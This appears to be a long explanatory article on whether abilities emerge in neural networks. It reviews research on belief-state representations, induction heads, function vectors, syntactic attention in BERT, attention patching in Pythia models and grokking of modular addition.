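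Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, it took 11. Tracking every combination would have required 135 by the same measure. The network in this experiment had only 120 dimensions, so it had no room for the larger representation, but the team reports that networks with 480 dimensions also tended strongly toward the smaller one. The measure leaves out the remaining 5% of the variation, which could still contain information that the network uses.

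They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes the observer's uncertainty about one process depend on the others, so tracking each process separately loses useful information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They then gradually expanded into more dimensions, most clearly when there was a lot of noise, and predicted better as a result. Better prediction can therefore come with a less compact representation, which fits poorly with a definition that ties emergence to compression.

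There is much less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to have more dimensions than the network, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes in large pretrained models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Several features can seem to form a triangle because each responds to a different range of the same variable. Only one candidate shape had support from both prediction and intervention.

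### Orbits without Newton

A network may contain a compact representation but not rely on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, the *inductive-bias probe*, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* It examines a network's outputs after further training, not its activations. In the Othello version, they give every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a small number of labelled games. They then repeat this with new random labels. A network that generalises from the position should give the same label to two games that reached the same position by different routes, and should often give different labels to games that reached different positions.

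In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' coordinates in millions of simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. The researchers trained the network further on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

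They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law behind the predictions in five different samples of solar systems, and found a different law each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law.

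The comparison may be a little unfair because the transformer saw only positions, whereas the comparison model was given the masses. When a star is far heavier than its planet, the orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, since a heavy planet and a light one would follow nearly the same path. Some of the strange formulas may therefore reflect missing information. But the poor results show that the network could predict orbits almost perfectly without having a readily usable version of Newton's law, just as Kepler could predict orbits from their shapes without knowing about gravitational force.

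In Othello, networks tended to treat positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, some got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Grouping positions by their legal moves is also a coarse-graining, and a very efficient one for predicting the next move. However, it loses information about later moves, because two positions that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later.

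This seems to contradict both the near-perfect linear probes for OthelloGPT and the networks that separated belief states with the same next-token prediction. The results are compatible if a network can contain a distinction without tending to use it when learning a new task. Where the distinction is stored may also matter, since in the process with the matching bits it was no longer clear at the final layer, which normally supplies the output.

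### Large language models

Researchers can't specify the correct hidden state in advance for a model trained on ordinary text, so they have to find the variables from the model itself. One method is to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how internal features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. A feature that had the same role in graphs for many prompts would be a candidate for a shared internal variable. But in a passage that Krakauer and colleagues quote, Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model's mechanisms are very complex even in relatively simple contexts, and that describing them faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

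This is evidence against a compact mechanism, at least when these features are the units of description, but it doesn't exclude compact variables. A complete graph of how OthelloGPT computes the board would also be large, because it involves many local rules, but 64 variables still describe the board.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different kind of shared variable in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea comes from a theory that a small part of human brain activity is available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses, while most processing remains automatic. To look for something similar in language models, they developed the *Jacobian lens*. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs,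 averaged over many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Anthropic invited a commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists behind the brain theory. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes these representations as lying in a band of intermediate layers.

A model that can use one representation of a concept for several purposes doesn't need a separate copy for each, which is a form of economy. An average effect across contexts is also better evidence of a shared variable than an effect on a single prompt. But it doesn't show that the model's other activations are irrelevant to its behaviour once the variable is known. Two internal states could contain the same reportable concepts and still lead to different answers because of automatic processing outside the workspace. To establish compactness, researchers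 would have to show that a small number of these concepts predicts the model's behaviour on a task about as well as its full activations do.

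## What changes inside a network when induction heads form?

An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. Researchers have tracked how these heads form in dozens of language models trained on ordinary text, and in very small models they can explain the mechanism from the weights. Induction heads are a good test of the internal criterion because researchers can measure the new structure, when it appears and how it affects prediction.

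### A circuit of two heads

Suppose the input is "plum seven coat hat plum". The first "plum" was followed by "seven", so "seven" is a reasonable guess for the next word. Two attention heads in different layers produce this guess. The *previous-token head*, in the earlier layer, marks each token with information about the token just before it.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
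|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | none |
| 2 | seven | plum |
| 3 | coat | seven |
| 4 | hat | coat |
| 5 | plum | hat |

The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these marks. The current token is "plum", and only position 2 has that mark, so the head attends mostly to position 2 and copies the token there, making "seven" more probable as the next word. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

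An induction circuit needs more than one layer of attention. A head scores an earlier token by comparing a *query*, computed from the current token's activations, with a *key*, computed from the earlier token's activations. In the first layer, those activations reflect only the token itself and perhaps its position. In the sequence "plum seven coat hat plum", the right guess for the next token is "seven", while in "coat seven plum hat plum" it is "hat". Both sequences have "seven" in position 2 and "plum" in position 5, so a first-layer head has to give "seven" the same score in both, even though it follows "plum" only in the first. Another head must first add information about which token came before.

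According to Kendiukhov, a model with a single layer of attention can learn which token usually follows another. It can also learn *skip-trigrams*, in which a token further back changes the prediction. For example, "mind" is more likely to follow "in" if "keep" appeared earlier. Both kinds of association are fixed by the training data, so they don't help the model predict a new pair of tokens.

### The change during training

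The main study of how these heads form is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). It analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small ones had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, while others also had the usual MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform each token's activations separately. A series of larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

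To find induction heads, the team generated 25 random tokens and repeated the sequence four times. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help predict them. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens that came just after earlier occurrences of the current one. To count as an induction head, a head must have a high score and also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

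The team measured in-context learning separately, with the score

loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of the earlier text has a lower loss at the 500th token, so a more negative score is better. Before the change, the difference was smaller than 0.15 nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, which means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

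In the larger models, this improvement came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1–2% of the way through. In the small models, it came between 1 and 3 billion. Induction heads formed during the same period. The overall loss also fell unusually steeply for a while, leaving a bump in the loss curve, the only place where it was not convex. Models with one layer had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

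The changes in how well the models predicted individual words are consistent with induction heads copying earlier text. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language skill would not explain that mistake.

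### Cause or coincidence?

The shared timing is only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might be learning to combine heads across layers in general at this point, which could produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. The timing is also less precise for the larger models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, with the number of training steps doubling from one checkpoint to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans about one doubling. The evidence of an abrupt change is much better for the small models, which had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints.

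To get closer to a cause, the team changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. This does the previous-token head's job inside a single layer. One-layer models with the change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This supports a causal link, although the change might also help other mechanisms that depend on the preceding token.

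Ablation gave the strongest evidence. The team removed heads one at a time while keeping all the attention patterns as they were, and found that induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in small models made only of attention heads. In small models with MLP layers the results were less conclusive, since removing a head can also disrupt those layers. The team did not run ablations on the larger models because they would have taken a lot of compute.

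Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for the claim that induction heads produce *most* in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
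| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of more abstract copying | None | None | Plausibility |
| Analysis of the mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Extrapolation from small models | None | None | Analogy |

The examples of abstract copying come from a model with 13 billion parameters. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one induction head attended to the word that should come next. Another head was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random tokens. The team therefore suggested that large models use a "fuzzy" kind of induction, in which the current token only has to resemble the earlier one. These few selected heads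 make the idea plausible, but they don't show how much in-context learning works this way.

### Why the heads form abruptly

The parts of the circuit are of little use separately. The previous-token head's marks don't help unless a later head reads them, and the later head can't find a match without them. Finding a match also has no effect unless the later head copies the token it has found.

As a rough model, suppose the strengths of marking, matching and copying each range from 0 to 1, and the benefit is their product. If all three are at 0.1, raising one to 0.2 increases the benefit by only 0.001. If the other two are at 0.9, the same step increases it by 0.081, or 81 times as much. Training follows the slope of the loss, so progress is very slow at first and then accelerates.

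In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (2023), Reddy traces the sudden formation of an induction head in a small attention-only network to nested steps that the network learns in sequence, each of which depends on the others. Singh and colleagues tested the dependencies more directly in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024). They held selected activations fixed throughout training, so that part of the circuit was in effect already working, and identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change.

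In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the formation of the induction head. The time until the head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple the time. This result could help forecast when induction heads will form, but its exact form comes from a simplified network.

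Attention patterns also seem to be the bottleneck in ordinary language models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that patching learned attention patterns into a slightly earlier checkpoint of a Pythia model gives that checkpoint an ability it did not yet have.

### The challenge from function vectors

In-context learning usually refers to *few-shot learning*, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt, as in the addition tests on GPT-3. This is more specific than a lower loss late in a text. Suppose a prompt contains ten pairs of countries and capitals, such as "Peru: Lima", and ends with "Kenya:". A head that only copies can't supply "Nairobi", because it appears nowhere in the prompt.

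Some attention heads seem to represent the task itself. Their output for a given task, averaged over many prompts, forms part of a *function vector*. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified these heads by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that "Peru" might be paired with "Oslo", and then replacing a head's output with its average from correct prompts. A head is a function-vector head if this replacement makes the right answer more probable.

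Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure had no members in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction measure, as induction heads did on the function-vector measure. Removing the best induction heads could therefore also remove heads that represent the task.

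To separate the effects, they removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

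This is strong evidence against a broad version of the original claim, but Yin and Steinhardt also used the original score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. The score is a poor guide to few-shot learning, however. Olsson and colleagues had found it to be almost the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers.

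The results for small models are harder to reconcile. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the loss measure no more than removing random heads, whereas Anthropic's ablations had large effects in small models. The methods differed in that Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads with averages, spared heads that scored highly on both measures, and used models with MLP layers.

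Induction heads may also matter for few-shot learning earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't test this, because the induction stage is already over. A better test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appear.

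The original claim holds up well for tasks that require continuing patterns of tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to learn to predict artificial sequences from the prompt. Removing the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a model with 3 billion much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

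### Does this count as emergence?

Under the 2025 definition, the ability to continue a repeated random sequence is emergent only if it depends on a coarse-grained variable. The obvious candidate is the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. A huge number of texts share the same value of this variable, and once it is known, the rest of the sequence hardly helps to predict the next token. The induction circuit is also much more compact than a lookup table, which would need more than four billion entries to cover every ordered pair in the Anthropic models' vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. It applies one rule to every pair, including pairs that never appeared in training, so it also meets the generalisation condition.

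In a replication published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how completely simple rules describe the heads in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention pattern with a rule and calculated how much of the loss from removing the head the rule recovered. The rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule based mainly on exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. The simple description therefore captures most of what the induction head does, but the remaining quarter depends on details it leaves out.

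The case for emergence has to rest on the compact rule. The abruptness with which induction heads form adds little to that case, because the nested steps and interacting subcircuits resemble a program that works only once its last part is in place, and Krakauer and colleagues don't count that as emergence. The three dimensions found by Muşat and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they describe how the weights change during training, not what the network represents when it processes text.

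Olsson and colleagues found signs that some of GPT-2's induction heads work differently. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous "plum" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Although the components do different jobs, the same coarse description predicts the result. This is desirable in a macro variable, but it also means that finding the rule doesn't reveal which circuit implements it.

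Small models' ability to continue repeated sequences is therefore a good example of emergence under the 2025 definition, if the definition allows other details to have some influence. Few-shot learning in larger models is a separate ability, and induction heads don't account for it. A function vector might, because many different sets of examples for the same task produce roughly the same vector. Inserting the vector can restore the right answer when the examples are misleading, so it has a causal effect. To show that the vector screens off the examples, researchers would have to hold it fixed, change the examples, and find that the model's answers stayed the same.

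## Do other sudden gains in language models have an internal cause?

Researchers have linked several other sudden gains, including in grammar and copying, to changes in which tokens a model's attention heads attend to. As with induction heads, shared timing doesn't show that the change in attention causes the gain, so the most useful experiments change the attention patterns and check whether the ability changes too.

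### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an early transformer. During training, 15% of the tokens in a text are hidden, and BERT predicts them from the words on both sides.

Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds". Chen and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure*. To measure it, they picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often its strongest attention joined a word to the word it grammatically depends on.

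They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

To date each change, they looked for the training step t at which a score f bends upwards most sharply. This is the step that maximises

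[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

If a score rises by 1 point in the 5,000 steps before t and by 10 points in the 5,000 steps after it, the value is the difference, 9. In all three training runs, the attention structure appeared within a short window, and the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply only after the structure had appeared. Continuous versions of both scores changed just as clearly, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jumps.

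The structure appeared before grammatical ability, so the ability is unlikely to have produced it, but something else could have produced both. There was also a reason to doubt that the structure produced the ability, because among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

### Training without the structure

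To test for a cause, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective to

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. These are the averages over three runs after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
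| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Models trained under the penalty never showed a clear jump in grammatical ability. This is good evidence that the structure contributes to the jump. But the paper's claim that the structure is "necessary" for grammatical ability is a little too strong, because a model without it still got two thirds of the pairs right. Chen and colleagues accept that such models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the grammar.

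Rewarding the structure made the loss much worse and did not improve grammar. Perhaps the structure only has to pass a threshold. That would explain why the 25 finished models showed no correlation, since all of them may have passed it.

The penalty is also imprecise. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them may discourage attention to nearby words in general. Attention in the penalised models did depend less on distance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause may be something closely associated with the structure. Their best reply is that lifting the penalty at different times changed when the structure appeared, and the jump in grammar still came after it.

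Interfering with training has an advantage over ablating a finished model. A finished model might fail without a component only because other parts have come to depend on it, even if the ability could have developed without it.

The penalty's effect also depended on its timing. A brief penalty at the start made the structure appear earlier and more strongly. It also improved loss slightly, but this improvement was no longer significant after longer training. At around 6,000 steps, the penalised models began to improve by another strategy, which seems to rely on more distant context. If the penalty lasted well beyond that point, the usual spike in syntactic attention never appeared.

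### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues intervened on saved checkpoints instead of on training. They used openly available Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Each of their main tests is a single prompt. The copying prompt contains a string, then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. In the other tests, the model has to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

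They count an ability as emerged if the correct token is the model's most probable next token at the end of training. The *point of emergence* is the first training step at which this is true. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they estimate this point as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. This definition is behavioural and uses a threshold, but the probability of the correct token also jumped between those two checkpoints.

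All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied considerably between models of the same size.

To look for a cause, the team ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced each head's attention proportions, one head at a time, with those from the later checkpoint and recorded how much more probable the right answer became. They then replaced the proportions of the 16 most effective heads at the same time. They left out heads that had only shifted attention towards the first token, because this shift is common and hard to connect with any task.

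Patching recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right answer, and the share recovered grew with the number of heads patched. The team doesn't give a single figure for that share. In the copying test, two of the heads formed the same kind of pair as in an induction circuit.

This is causal evidence. The patch changes only where the heads attend. The information they carry and the processing in later layers still come from the earlier checkpoint, so that checkpoint already had most of what it needed for the prompt and mainly lacked the right attention pattern.

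However, the patch inserts the later model's attention for that specific prompt. If the right answer is "9" and the patch points a copying head at an earlier "9", it nearly supplies the answer. The experiment therefore shows that finding the right token was the missing step, but the patch doesn't enable the earlier checkpoint to find the right token in other prompts.

Using single prompts also makes the abilities look more unified than they are. The same model became able to copy different strings at different times. For seven of the models with 410 million parameters, the team compared the 16 most effective heads for different strings. The lists for two strings shared six heads on average, almost five times the overlap expected by chance, but the number ranged from two to ten depending on the model. Some of the same heads therefore help copy different strings, but the causal structure varies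 from prompt to prompt. Nobody knows yet whether these results apply to more sophisticated abilities or to models with billions of parameters.

### A task with a known attention pattern

No one can say in advance which attention pattern is correct for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task where the correct pattern is known. The network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, output bit 5 might always depend on input bits 2, 7 and 11. If those are 1, 0 and 1, output bit 5 is 0.

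A one-layer transformer learned this in steps. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped as the network learned an individual output bit. During one drop the team examined closely, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the right inputs.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so the team also raised every head's attention scores for the correct inputs by a fixed amount throughout training. With this help, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depends on eight inputs, a network without help made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with help finished in under 1,000.

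Searching for the right inputs is therefore the slow part of this task. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. These counts fit the finding that outputs are hardest to learn when they depend on about half the inputs and easy to learn when they depend on all of them.

Giving the network more attention heads also helped, and the team suggests this is because each head searches separately. If so, this could be one reason larger language models acquire abilities earlier. But the right inputs in this task are always in the same positions, while an induction head has to attend to different positions in each text, so the two kinds of pattern may not be equally hard to find.

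### When identical models turn out differently

The variation between Pythia models of the same size agrees with the addition results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. The researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results were *bimodal*, or split into two clusters, but every run failed at the smallest size.

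Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 0%. If making the network larger raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%, the average score rises only from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped while the average rose more smoothly. The chance of success changed abruptly only once, when networks went from two layers to three and highly successful runs first appeared.

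A jump in an average can also be misleading. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "The dog that has barked is asleep" into "Is the dog that has barked asleep?", moving the main verb's auxiliary. A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, producing "Has the dog that barked is asleep?" The training questions fitted both rules, but some of the other training sentences favoured the English one. When those sentences made up 10% of the mixture, average accuracy on new questions jumped from near 0% to about 80%. But some models still scored about 0% while others scored between 80% and 100%, so the average gave the false impression that the models in general had become fairly good at the task.

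A similar split appeared in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers made 80 versions of the model by replacing parts of its final layers with random values, then trained each version further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. Much of the jump therefore came from learning to give a valid answer.

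These experiments measured outputs, so they don't identify an internal cause, but they provide a useful comparison for finding one. If two models have the same size and training data but only one has the ability, a difference between their circuits can't be a side effect of size.

### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss

An ability can also appear suddenly without a visible change in the loss. If a model learns a hundred skills abruptly, each at a different time, and each lowers the average loss by the same small amount, the average loss will appear to fall smoothly.

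Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such events. It divides the loss in two ways. It follows each training example separately, and it also separates the movement of the weights into different directions. For one example and one direction between two checkpoints,

change in loss ≈ slope of the loss along the direction × distance the weights moved along it,

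plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, the movement lowers the loss on that example by about 0.2. The method uses directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, and then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction.

One test of POLCA used a model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as units and hundreds. POLCA found these groups and also a group of examples that required carrying. This is useful because predicting a digit that depends on a carry also requires other skills, and an ordinary loss curve mixes their effects.

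The result shows that certain examples improved at similar times along the same direction of weight change. To call this a shared skill, Kangaslahti and colleagues have to assume the examples improved for the same reason. A direction can also involve weights throughout the network, so it isn't a circuit. The method can help researchers decide when and where to look for a circuit that carries the ability, but they would still have to intervene on the circuit to show that it does.

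If sudden changes of this kind are common, suddenness is also a poor way to distinguish emergence from ordinary learning.

### Neurons for "who did what"

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) use "emergent" for information that a model acquires from predicting text, before any training on a specific task. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and tested whether the models could identify *semantic roles*, such as who did something (the agent) and when. For example, given "The dog took a long walk in the park", a model has to answer "Who took a walk?"

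The researchers compared pretrained models with frozen transformer layers to untrained models that received the same further training. Scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Parameters, without embeddings | Untrained layers | Pretrained layers, frozen | All layers trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| 3.2 million | 25.3% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
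| 18.9 million | 25.5% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| 56.7 million | 26.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

Pretraining clearly provides useful information, but there is no sudden gain to explain. The scores rise steadily with size.

To see whether particular neurons mattered, Griffiths and Musolesi disabled those that responded selectively to a role, trained the model on the task, and measured its score for that role. Disabling "time" neurons lowered the score at every size, by 2.4 or 4.9 percentage points. Disabling "agent" neurons lowered it by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones.

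Although this is an intervention, most of the effects are too small to establish much. Each figure comes from a single training run, and even the intact models scored below 8% overall on this test. The scores also appear to be out of 41 questions about time and 104 about agents. If so, the "consistent" effect of the time neurons is a difference of one or two questions. The change in the agent neurons is more credible because a similar pattern appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia models across five seeds. It suggests that a component with a clear function in a small model may not have the same function in a larger one, where, according to the paper, information about roles is spread more widely.

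### New structure can make a network more complex

None of these causal results shows that a network has become more compact, which Krakauer and colleagues' compression condition would require. In the BERT experiments, the model even became less compact during part of training. Chen and colleagues estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the model's representations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. It fell for most of training but rose abruptly between the appearance of the attention structure and the jump in grammatical ability. Another measure of complexity, based on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights, rose during the same period.

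Each specialised head is easy to describe because it follows a grammatical relation. A network can therefore gain a simple, useful variable while its representations as a whole become more complex.

The task with 16 bits shows why compactness also depends on what a structure is compared with. Before learning, the network's attention is spread almost evenly over the inputs, so a short description is enough. After learning, a full description has to list 48 links, three for each output bit. This new structure causes the gain, and it takes longer to describe than what it replaced. But it is far more compact than a table of the right answers for all 65,536 possible inputs, which a network would have to store if it memorised the task.

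## Can gradual internal change produce a sudden gain?

In a few toy tasks, researchers understand the mechanism a network learns well enough to measure it at every checkpoint, even long before the network's answers improve. These measurements show that the mechanism can grow for most of training while the network's test score barely changes.

### Addition that wraps around

Modular addition works like a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, with 113 in place of 12, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

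The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the pairs held out for testing. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. This is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. In these experiments, grokking depended on *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Networks with less weight decay took much longer to generalise, and those without it or some similar constraint never did. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared, and the training and test losses fell together.

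### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the trained weights. The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, so it has to add angles with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

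sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 270° and 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

Each possible answer then gets a score, which is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much, 0.87. A second frequency helps separate them. If each hour is 150° instead of 30°, then after removing whole turns, 9 is still at 270°, 5 is at 30°, and their sum is 300°, which is also the new angle for 2. The neighbours of 2 are now 150° away from it.

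| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network mainly used five frequencies. Depending on the frequency, increasing the input by one turned the angle by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full circle.

A weighted sum of these five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Modular addition is therefore a stronger case under the internal criterion than OthelloGPT, because the 113 pairs that produce each answer share the same five angles, the network predicts better without the remaining detail, and the procedure that computes the angles is compact.

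### The circuit grows before the score moves

The team knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, internal quantities that change smoothly before a sudden gain in performance. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the five important frequencies in the output and measured the network's loss. For the *excluded loss*, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should do little harm to a network that relies on memorisation. The excluded loss should rise if the network has begun to use the circuit on pairs it had already memorised.

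| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs with no visible sign in either the training loss or the test loss. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives the change, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. During cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

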